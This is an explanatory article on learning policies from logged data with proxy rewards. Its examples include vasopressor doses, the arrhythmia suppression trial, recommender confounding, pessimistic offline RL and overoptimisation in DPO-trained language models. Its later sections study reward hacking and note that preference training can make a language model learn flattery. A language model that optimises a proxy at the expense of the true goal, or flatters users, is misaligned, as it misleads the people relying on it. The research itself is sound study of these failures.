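Compared with the low dose, the high dose brings another 40% of patients up to the target, which would raise survival by 8 points if nothing else changed. But at any given pressure, high-dose patients die more often, perhaps because the drug also narrows the vessels that supply the gut. This lowers survival by 15 points among patients who reach the target and 20 among those who do not, or 15.5 on average. Overall, survival falls from 80% at the low dose to 72.5% at the high dose.

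If the log records both dose and survival, a designer can detect the harm by comparing the survival rates, 80% and 72.5%. A log that records only doses and pressures contains no evidence of the harm. The evidence for the proxy may then come from a separate study that reported 85.3% against 69.0% without separating the doses.

Recording survival is still not enough to show a dose's effect unless comparable patients received each dose. Suppose instead that doctors gave the high dose only to the sickest patients, and that only 65% of those 200 patients would have survived on the low dose. The high dose then raised their survival rate by 7.5 percentage points, even though every number in the table is the same as before.

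### The surrogate paradox

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters to patients. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named cases like the dose example the "surrogate paradox". The treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets several of the criteria statisticians had proposed.

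The most influential criterion comes from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. He wanted a test of the treatment's effect on the surrogate to be a valid test of its effect on the outcome as well. In practice this means that the surrogate must predict the outcome, and that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome:

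$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Here $T$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome. In the dose example, survival among patients at target pressure would have to be the same for both doses. It is 90% for the low dose and 75% for the high dose, so target pressure does not meet this condition.

The criterion would have caught the problem, but only a designer with survival data could have applied it. It also covers only the treatments being compared. A surrogate that works for comparing two doses of one drug may not work for a third dose or a different drug, and a learner searches through many policies.

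Many statisticians consider the criterion too strict for everyday use. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since hardly any measurement captures everything that a treatment does. Meeting it also doesn't prove causation, because the underlying statistical model leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains. The criterion describes a population, so it can hold while a version of the paradox still affects individual patients, as a counterexample in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows.

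A less demanding set of conditions also rules out the paradox for a population. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) takes them from work by Parast and colleagues:

- Within each treatment group, patients with a higher surrogate value tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment makes high surrogate values at least as likely as they were without it, wherever one draws the line for "high".
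- Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The high dose meets the conditions on association and pressure, but high-dose patients do worse than low-dose patients at the same pressure. These conditions rule out a treatment only for extra harm, while Prentice's criterion would also rule out one with extra benefits that the surrogate misses. Checking for extra harm still requires outcome data.

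A treatment can also produce the paradox by improving the surrogate in patients whose survival doesn't depend on it and worsening it in patients whose survival does. Suppose a drug brings 30 patients who would have survived anyway up to the target pressure, and pushes 10 patients who needed that pressure to live below it. The number of patients at the target rises by 20, but 10 more patients die.

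### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

The best-known real case concerns heart-attack survivors with frequent premature beats in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats are a risk factor for sudden death, and several drugs suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them saves lives.

Full enrolment began in 1987, after a pilot study of 500 patients. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's page *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients needed at least six premature beats an hour and a limited pumping capacity. Each patient first tried the drugs without blinding. Only those who tolerated a drug, and whose premature beats fell by at least 80% and runs of rapid beats by at least 90%, entered the randomised comparison. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded well on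 the proxy. Researchers then randomly assigned each patient the active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months for patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, and their placebos:

| | Active drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6–4.5) |
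| Arrhythmic death or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7–8.5) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, until excess deaths ended that part early too.

This is strong evidence because randomisation made the groups comparable and the researchers counted deaths, but it concerns particular drugs in particular patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors later extended the result to heart conditions the trial had not covered.

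A log of heart recordings would not have shown the harm, since the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. Records of fainting, heart failure, recurrent heart attacks and angina would also have revealed little, because these were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups.

Even a log that included deaths might have misled a learner. A later analysis of the trial's patients found that those whose premature beats were easy to suppress had a lower risk of arrhythmic death than those whose beats were hard to suppress (relative risk 0.59, or 0.66 after adjustment for other differences). Someone comparing patients with successful and unsuccessful suppression in ordinary records could easily have credited the drugs with this difference, even though patients with easily suppressed beats were at lower risk to begin with.

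### The right reward and the wrong estimate

In the other invented example, the reward is survival itself, so there is no gap between the proxy and the goal. The treatment lowers survival from 95% to 90% in mildly ill patients and from 60% to 55% in severely ill ones. Doctors gave it to 480 of 600 mildly ill patients but only 80 of 400 severely ill ones. The treatment might be an operation that surgeons offer mainly to people strong enough to bear it.

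| Survivors | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 432 of 480 (90%) | 114 of 120 (95%) |
| Severely ill | 44 of 80 (55%) | 192 of 320 (60%) |
| All patients | 476 of 560 (85.0%) | 306 of 440 (69.5%) |

Nobody recorded severity, so the learner has only the bottom row, where the treatment appears to raise survival by 15.5 percentage points. The learner recommends it for everyone and predicts that 85.0% will live. In fact 76% would, because 90% of 600 patients and 55% of the other 400 would survive. Under current practice 78.2% survive, and 81% would if doctors stopped using the treatment.

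Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the confounder is the patient's condition, the doctor's reason for giving or withholding the treatment. It made early fluids for sepsis look harmful, and here it makes a harmful treatment look useful. Medical records are especially prone to it because doctors are trained to choose treatments based on the patient's condition, and much of what they notice at the bedside, such as the patient's colour or the family's account of the past week, is never recorded.

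In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a program trained on the records of pneumonia patients. It had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Doctors consider asthma a serious added danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

The rule correctly predicted outcomes for patients under existing care. But the project was meant to help decide which patients doctors could safely treat at home, and a hospital that followed the rule would have sent home the kind of patients who had been surviving because of intensive care. The team noticed the problem because one of its models consisted of readable rules. It decided not to use a more accurate neural network trained on the same data because the network might have learned similar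 patterns that nobody could see.

### Confounding in recommender logs

Researchers studying recommenders often work with published logs that leave out the users' characteristics, and companies often ignore part of the data they store. Information can therefore be missing from the analysis, even though a company seems better placed than a hospital because its own software made the logged decisions.

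*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) examines the case in which those characteristics are missing. Its example has two groups of users and two items. Everyone in the smaller group likes the niche item, and nobody in the larger group does. The broad item appeals to 70% of each group. The old software had access to each user's group and usually showed the item that group liked more.

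Suppose the niche group makes up 40% of users and the software showed each user the better item 90% of the time. In 1,000 recommendations, it showed the niche item to 360 niche users, who all clicked, and to 60 others, who did not. The niche item's click rate in the log is therefore 360 out of 420, or 86%, while the broad item's is 70%. A learner without data on the groups would show everyone the niche item, and only 40% would click.

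Importance weighting can correct this error if the analyst knows the old software's probabilities for each user. It counts a logged reward more heavily if the old software was unlikely to take that action. Each click on the niche item came from a user who had a 90% chance of seeing it, so the 360 clicks count as 400 (360 / 0.9), which gives the correct rate of 40%. An analyst without the user data has to estimate the probability from the item's overall frequency, 42%. The 360 clicks then count as 857 (360 / 0.42), and the estimate is 86% again.

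The standard checks on such logs do not detect the error. One check compares the assumed probabilities with the frequencies in the data, but here the analyst took the probabilities from those frequencies, so they match automatically. Another checks that the weights average 1, but Jeunen and London prove that they still do when the analyst ignores a confounder. In the example, 420 of the 1,000 entries have a weight of 1/0.42 and the rest have a weight of 0, so the average is exactly 1.

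Jeunen and London also ran a simulation with 2 million samples, varying the size of the groups and how often the old software chose the worse item. The estimate picked the wrong item unless the old software's choices were close to random. The data were synthetic, so the result shows that the failure is possible and that ordinary checks miss it, but gives little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

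Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, treat the old recommender as the confounder. It selected what people saw, so their clicks reflect that selection as well as their tastes. Researchers then use those clicks to evaluate possible replacements for the recommender.

In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo show how a company can create a confounder from data it has. A team can safely ignore a user characteristic that affects clicks, as long as the policy that produced the log ignored it too. If the old policy used the characteristic and the new model leaves it out, the characteristic becomes a confounder.

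In their scenario, a team personalises recommendations with one feature, adds a second, and then drops the second because it is too costly to maintain. The team returns to the same training procedure that worked before, but the latest log comes from the policy that used both features, so the second feature is now a confounder. In a simulation with ten possible recommendations and 400,000 samples, the click rate fell on the day the team deployed the simpler model. It recovered the next day because the model trained only on the previous day's log, which by then came from a policy with one feature.

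An ordinary A/B test, in which a company runs two policies on different users at the same time, can prolong confounding. If one policy uses both features, the other uses only one, and both train on the combined log, confounding biases the simpler policy for as long as the test runs. The comparison then overstates the value of the dropped feature. Training each policy only on its own log prevents this but leaves each with less data.

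### Worlds that fit the same log

More data of the same kind would not have corrected the error in either medical example. If the dose log grew to a million patients but still had no survival column, the learner would only estimate more precisely the share of patients that each dose brings to the target, 50% and 90%. In the treatment example, a standard 95% confidence interval for the apparent benefit runs from about 10 to 21 points with 1,000 patients and from 15.3 to 15.6 with a million. The true effect, a loss of 5 points, is outside both intervals.

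The log can hide the failure because several possible worlds could have produced the same data. In one, a hidden factor, severity, affects both treatment and survival, and the treatment does harm. In another, there is no hidden factor, and the treatment raises survival from 69.5% to 85.0%. Both lead to 476 survivors among 560 treated patients and 306 among 440 untreated ones. The effect of the treatment is therefore nonidentifiable, meaning that no amount of data of this kind can determine it without further assumptions.

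Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2024), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, turn this into a measure of uncertainty. Let $z$ be the hidden factor and $\nu(z)$ how common each value of it is. For a single decision, a world is compatible with the log if it reproduces the logged frequency of every action and reward:

$$P(a, r) = \sum_z \nu(z)\, \pi_\beta(a \mid z)\, P(r \mid a, z)$$

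The share of patients who were treated and survived is 0.476 in the log and in both worlds. In the world with hidden severity, it is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.55, and in the world without a hidden factor, it is 0.56 × 0.85.

Pace and colleagues split the uncertainty about the value $Q$ of an action into three parts. Here $w$ is a compatible world and $\theta$ the parameters of the value model fitted in that world:

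$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(Q \mid \theta, w)]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid \theta, w])}_{\text{limited data}}\Big] + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid w])}_{\text{delphic}}$$

Some uncertainty comes from chance, because similar patients can fare differently, and more knowledge does not remove it. Uncertainty from limited data shrinks as the log grows. Delphic uncertainty, named for the ambiguity of oracles, is the disagreement between possible worlds that all fit the log. It would remain even with infinite data and no chance.

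In practice, they train several models on the same log, each with different assumptions about the hidden factor, and estimate the new policy's value with each one. The variance between the estimates is the delphic uncertainty. During training, the learner subtracts a multiple of this variance from the value of each action, so it tends to avoid actions whose value depends heavily on what the hidden factor might be.

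They tested the method on a simulation of sepsis in which the doctors knew whether a patient had diabetes but the log did not include it. Delphic uncertainty did not shrink with more data, and it grew as the doctors' choices depended more strongly on diabetes. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment in the simulation that diabetes confounded. Policies trained with the penalty did better than those from standard offline methods, especially when confounding was strong.

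They also used records of more than 33,000 real intensive-care stays. To create confounders they could check, they deleted up to 14 variables, such as age, weight and diagnosis, and later restored them to score the learned policies.

| Policy | Nothing deleted | Age deleted | All 14 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphic penalty | 67.6 | 66.5 | 62.2 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 68.2 | 64.4 | 59.3 |
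| Imitation of the doctors | 65.4 | 64.7 | 59.6 |

Conservative Q-learning is a standard offline method that gives low values to actions the log covers poorly. The delphic method adds a further penalty to it. With no variables deleted, this penalty made no clear difference. With all 14 deleted, conservative Q-learning lost 9 points and did no better than imitating the doctors, and adding the penalty recovered about 3 of those points.

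Six clinicians compared the policies blind on simulated patients, and they also preferred the delphic method in the confounded settings. No real patient received treatment based on these policies. The scores are estimates from the records and can correct only for the variables that the researchers had deleted, so a confounder that the hospital never recorded could still distort them. The reward was for avoiding circulatory failure, which is another proxy, and a policy can score well on it in every world compatible with the records and still harm patients.

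Penalizing disagreement also doesn't identify which world is real. In the treatment example, survival is 76% in one world and 85% in the other if everyone gets the treatment, and 81% and 69.5% if nobody does. The gap is larger when treatment is withheld, so with only these two worlds, withholding it would get the larger penalty even though it is the better choice. The learner would still recommend treating everyone.

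### What trying the policy would reveal

If a hospital in the treatment example gave everyone the treatment, it would soon find that 76% survived instead of the predicted 85%. To find out why, it could assign the treatment at random. About 76% of the treated and 81% of the untreated patients would then survive, which would show that the treatment was harmful even though nobody had recorded severity. If a recommender made some of its choices at random, its log would expose confounding in the same way.

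If a hospital in the dose example gave everyone the high dose, 90% of patients would reach the target pressure, as the learner predicted. If the hospital tracked only blood pressure, it would take this result as confirmation. Even a randomised trial would miss the harm unless it also counted deaths, as the arrhythmia trial did.

Measuring the goal also takes a larger trial than measuring the proxy. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 26 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 58% to 90% in the share who reach target pressure. It needs about 800 in each group for the same chance of detecting a fall in survival from 78.5% to 72.5%. The smaller trial would have, on average, roughly six deaths under the old policy and seven under the new one.

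## Does staying close to the data protect against a wrong reward?

Researchers introduced pessimism about poorly covered actions to prevent extrapolation errors, but it also affects what a program learns from a wrong reward. In some simulated tasks, pessimistic programs learned good behaviour from rewards that contained no information about the task. In other tasks, pessimism gave little or no protection because the log contained plenty of bad behaviour.

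### How pessimism works

Take the earlier log of 1,000 patients on vasopressors, where the reward is reaching a target blood pressure. Suppose that 4 of the low-dose patients had instead received a triple dose, and that all 4 reached the target. A learner that picks the highest average would give everyone the triple dose. A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty that is larger when the number of examples, $n(a)$, is smaller:

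$$\text{score}(a) = \hat r(a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(a)}}$$

With $c = 1$, the scores are:

| Dose | Patients | Reached target | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 796 | 50% | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| High | 200 | 90% | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Triple | 4 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The score is a rough lower bound on how well each dose works, and four successes are too few to make that bound high, so the learner now chooses the high dose. When decisions come in sequence, it applies the penalty at every step, so an action also loses value if it leads towards situations that the log covers poorly.

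Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) list several versions of this idea in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Some algorithms lower the value of rare actions or exclude them. Others penalise a policy for differing from the behaviour policy, or evaluate it under the least favourable model of the environment that fits the log. Conservative Q-learning includes the penalty in its value updates. All of them maximise a lower bound on the policy's value.

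How much data a learner needs depends on how well the log covers a policy. A common measure of coverage, for a single decision, is

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}\right]$$

The doctors' policy has a coefficient of 1. Giving everyone the high dose has a coefficient of 5, because a fifth of the logged patients received it. Giving everyone the triple dose has a coefficient of 250. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain that a learner without pessimism generally needs a log that covers every policy it might consider. A pessimistic learner can match any policy that the log covers well enough, and it will not do much worse than the policy that produced the log.

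These guarantees apply to the reward the learner is estimating. In the example, the learner still chooses the high dose, which increases deaths, because 200 patients are enough to estimate its effect on blood pressure. The penalty also shrinks as the log grows, to 0.002 with 200,000 high-dose patients.

### Good behaviour from meaningless rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 programs with five offline algorithms to see what happens when the reward is wrong. They replaced the true rewards in the logs with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward.

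The tasks came from two standard collections, D4RL and Meta-World. The D4RL logs cover three simulated robots that should move forward as fast as possible: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "halfcheetah". Each robot has five logs, ranging from random movement to expert performance. The Meta-World tasks are 15 jobs for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg.

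The table shows some of the D4RL results for ATAC, one of the algorithms with a theoretical guarantee of pessimism. A score of 100 is roughly an expert's performance.

| Log | Logged behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
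| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium hopper log, programs trained on the negative of the true reward scored more than twice as high as the logged behaviour, and higher than programs trained on the true reward. They stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the log, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged staying upright.

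Some of the Meta-World results were just as odd. On the peg-insertion task, a program that imitated the log succeeded 58% of the time. ATAC succeeded 82% of the time when trained with the true reward and 92% with the negated one.

### Why the reward hardly mattered

The simulator stops recording when the hopper falls. For the experiments with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also deleted the fall itself from the log. A hopper about to fall is therefore heading for a situation with no recorded continuation, to which a pessimistic learner gives a low value. Whatever the reward, the learner does best by staying where the data continue. In the medium log, the longest recordings also had the highest scores, so this strategy was enough to produce good behaviour.

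Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a problem with a constraint that nobody wrote down:

$$\max_\pi \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}[(s_t,a_t) \text{ outside the support}]\right] = 0$$

The sum counts the steps a policy takes outside the log's support, giving later steps less weight. The proof relies on the log having no reward data outside its support. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm has to do well under every reward function, within wide limits, that matches the logged rewards. Some of these functions impose a huge penalty outside the support, so a policy that often leaves it would do badly under them.

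Imitation does not have this property, because an action can be common in the log and still lead to a point where the recordings stop. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid containing lava and a key, which is the goal. Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner found the key with all three wrong rewards, but a program that imitated the log failed.

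When the reward is wrong, staying within the support produces good behaviour only if the log has what Li and colleagues call a positive bias. A log is $1/\varepsilon$-positively biased if every policy that stays within the support and scores nearly as well as possible on some wrong reward falls short of the best possible policy by no more than about $\varepsilon$ on the true reward. If the log also covers the best policy, their main theorem limits the learner's shortfall to $\varepsilon$ plus a term that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. A pessimistic learner can therefore do well if either the reward is right or the log has a strong positive bias.

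Expert data have such a bias because a policy can stay within the support only by doing roughly what the expert did. The hopper log has a *length bias*, meaning that longer recordings show better behaviour. A log can have this bias even when the policies that produced it are far from expert.

To estimate the strength of the bias, Li and colleagues train one program on each of the three wrong rewards and compare the worst true score with the best achievable score, $J^*$:

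$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}},\, J_{\text{random}},\, J_{\text{negated}})}$$

The estimate is infinite if even the worst program reaches $J^*$. If we take $J^*$ to be 100, the estimate from ATAC's scores is 11.8 for the medium hopper log and 1.7 for the medium-expert halfcheetah log.

This estimate requires running the programs and measuring their true reward, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with only a log of proxy rewards. It also covers only three wrong rewards, and another plausible proxy could do more damage than any of them if it favoured a harmful policy within the data's support.

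### Where the effect disappears

The halfcheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate quality. The medium-expert log contains behaviour scoring from 0 to nearly 100, and a program can stay close to the data while scoring anywhere in that range. With wrong rewards, ATAC scored between 41 and 46 on this log, well below imitation. On the medium log, wrong rewards led to scores of 41 to 43, about the same as imitation (42), while the true reward led to 51.

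Diverse data also weaken the effect. The medium-replay logs come from many different policies, so they contain more ways of staying upright, including poor ones. On the hopper version, ATAC scored 101.5 with the true reward and 48.1 with the negated one, which is still better than imitation. Li and colleagues point out that variety, which researchers usually want in a log, can hurt when the reward is unreliable.

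Protection against a wrong reward also depends on the algorithm. Conservative Q-learning is designed to be pessimistic, but on the medium walker log its score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero rewards and 1.2 with random rewards. ATAC scored about 77 with either wrong reward.

Some choices by Li and colleagues made success more likely. For most algorithms, they tried up to four levels of pessimism in the simulator for each log and reward, and kept the one with the best true performance. This check was not always reliable, as one combination scored 101 during tuning but only 59 in the final runs.

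The Meta-World experiments used a modified environment in which a recording ended with a special flag when the robot succeeded. The flag marks success as a state the learner can remain in forever. Without it, every recording would have lasted 500 steps, and the logs would generally have had no positive bias. The flag therefore gave the learner some information about the goal, even when the reward was meaningless.

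The theory predicts that a pessimistic learner will mostly stay safe if the log contains only safe states and some safe policy stays within the log's support. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks by deleting every unsafe step before training. ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, though only barely on one of them. On the four tasks that involved moving in circles, its safety cost was roughly three to six times the limit.

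Li and colleagues also warn that a log can be biased against what its users want. In that case, even the right reward does not produce the right behaviour. Suppose doctors at a hospital never offered a useful drug to patients over 80. A pessimistic learner would avoid the drug for those patients even if its reward were survival, because the log contains no examples of them receiving it.

### Hospital records have two kinds of ending

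Li and colleagues mention healthcare as a field where data may have a positive bias, because qualified people make the decisions and intervene before disasters. They ran no experiments on patient records, so we have to reason about whether such records meet their condition.

The hopper's recordings end early only when something goes wrong, but a hospital record ends when the patient dies or goes home. Suppose one patient dies on day 3, a second goes home on day 3, and a third is still in intensive care on day 20. A pessimistic learner that treats whatever follows the end of a record as unknown would rate the two short records equally bad and the long one best. It would then favour treatments that keep patients in hospital, even though long stays are often a sign of severe illness.

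To avoid this, the designers could mark both death and discharge as final states. But death would then be inside the support, and pessimism would not keep the learner away from it. Li and colleagues deleted the falls from their logs because otherwise the agent "can stay within support by falling".

The designers could also delete the deaths and mark only discharge as a final state. This resembles the success flag in Meta-World, and it would push the learner towards discharging patients alive. But it works only if the log records who survived, and designers with that information could put it in the reward instead. The theorem also assumes that some policy never leaves the support. No treatment policy can save every intensive-care patient, so with the deaths deleted, every policy sometimes leaves the support and the assumption fails.

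The doctors' skill is a better reason to expect a positive bias. Staying close to what they did rules out absurd treatments, such as the triple dose. However, a hospital log combines the habits of many doctors, and some of those habits may be harmful. Restricting the learner to treatments in the log limits how bad the result can be, but in the original dose example the log contains both doses. The learner therefore still chooses the high dose, and fewer patients survive than under the doctors' own practice.

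### Limiting the distance from current practice

*Correlated Proxies* studies closeness to a base policy, such as current practice, as a remedy specifically for wrong rewards. It defines a proxy as a reward that is correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a policy with lower true reward than the base policy, so a policy that improves only slightly on current practice does not count as reward hacking, even if it is disappointing.

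This definition leads to a lower bound on the true reward. Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, $r$ the correlation, and $\sigma_*$ and $\tilde\sigma$ the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. With values measured as averages per step,

$$\frac{J_*(\pi) - J_*(\pi_0)}{\sigma_*} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left[\frac{\tilde J(\pi) - \tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right]$$

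The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. For each situation and action, we divide how often the new policy visits that pair by how often the base policy does. The divergence is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. For a single decision, it equals the coverage coefficient minus 1.

The bound follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. In units of standard deviations, the proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a leftover that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. A new policy can raise the proxy by raising only the leftover. But it can raise the leftover's average by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

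In the original dose example, if the true reward for each combination of dose and pressure is its survival rate, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.80. Giving everyone the high dose raises the proxy by 0.65 standard deviations and has a chi-squared divergence of 4. The leftover could account for as much as $\sqrt{0.355 \times 4} = 1.19$ standard deviations, more than the whole gain. Under the bound, survival could fall by up to 6.8 percentage points, and it actually falls by 6.

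A learner that maximised the right-hand side would leave the doctors' practice unchanged, because any shift towards the high dose would raise the penalty by more than it raised the proxy. The learner would give more patients the high dose only if the correlation were above about 0.95. But the designers need some survival data to calculate the correlation, and if they have enough to compare the doses directly, they do not need the bound.

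*Correlated Proxies* reports experiments in four realistic settings and a small grid. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the goal was short journeys. Self-driving cars that optimised only speed blocked a motorway slip road, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.

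The table compares a penalty on differences in action probabilities with a penalty on differences in visits. All figures are true rewards, so higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Action penalty (KL) | Visit penalty (chi-squared) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
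| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes (grid) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For the language model, penalising visits amounts to penalising actions, so the two columns differ only in the type of divergence. Optimising the proxy without a penalty did serious harm in every setting, while every policy trained with the visit penalty beat the base policy. But the figures are medians of five runs at the best-performing penalty strength, and finding that strength required the true reward.

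Penalising differences in action may not be enough, as the insulin results show. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in every decision, but the patient's glucose gradually leaves the healthy range. The penalty on visits captures this drift. *Correlated Proxies* proves that, in general, almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound on the true reward. This matters for offline learning because many of its algorithms restrict only the actions.

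The type of divergence also matters. Language models usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The logarithm makes KL fairly insensitive to a rare answer becoming common. In the earlier example with a rare harmful answer, average quality turned negative as the strength of optimisation rose from 2 to 4. Over the same range, KL rose from 0.35 to 0.90, while the chi-squared divergence rose from 0.7 to 10. Most of the increase in chi-squared came from the harmful answer, which became almost 100 times as common as it was originally.

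All of this training was interactive. Each new policy ran in a simulator or generated new answers, so its visits could be compared directly with the base policy's. An offline learner would have to estimate those visits from the log, which brings back the problem of extrapolation. *Correlated Proxies* leaves offline learning to future work, so its experiments are only indirect evidence about the offline case.

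### Language models trained on recorded preferences

Developers also train language models on fixed logs. Each entry contains a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a person preferred. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how answer quality changes under optimisation against a reward model learned from such preferences. A second, fixed reward model stood in for people. In the experiments, the language model produced new answers and the learned reward model scored them.

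Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both steps. It trains the language model directly on the log by minimising, for each pair,

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected answer and $\pi_0$ the model before this training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The formula rewards the model for raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. A larger $\beta$ is meant to keep the model closer to $\pi_0$.

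Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from $\pi_0$, their win rate first rose and then fell. With the weaker constraints, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

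The problem varied by method and model. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for the tendency to write longer summaries did not remove the decline. A model's accuracy at predicting human preferences was also a poor guide to the quality of its summaries, so a standard test on a held-out part of the log would not have shown when to stop training.

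Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to answers that the log does not contain. Suppose the log has two entries for a prompt, one where a person preferred answer A to answer B and one where the preference was reversed. Nobody rated answer C. If the original model gave A and B the same probability, DPO's formula requires only that they remain equally likely. A model that gives A and B 50% each satisfies this requirement, and so does one that gives them 0.1% each and C the other 99.8%. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the log.

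Huang and colleagues argue that better algorithms can prevent much of this deterioration without more data. They prove that KL is too weak a penalty, and their algorithm, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty by changing one line of DPO. χPO can match any policy that the log covers well, even if the log covers other policies badly. Adding ordinary imitation to DPO is simpler but lacks this guarantee for realistic language models.

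However, this guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the true reward apart from random error, so it addresses the estimation gap but not the proxy gap. If people consistently prefer flattering answers to accurate ones, χPO will learn flattery more reliably. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can offer the same guarantee for preferences in general, including those that no single reward can describe.

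### What closeness gives up

A policy that stays close to current practice cannot improve on it by much. In the traffic and insulin simulators, policies trained with the visit penalty still achieved about 85% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator they achieved only 11%, and the best of the other penalties gave about 21%. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage caused by restrictions, and staying close to the base policy could not supply that missing information.

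In the dose example, the cautious learner keeps survival at 78.5%. The doctors could have reached 80% by giving everyone the low dose, which is the best-covered action in the log. The learner misses this improvement because its proxy favors higher doses.

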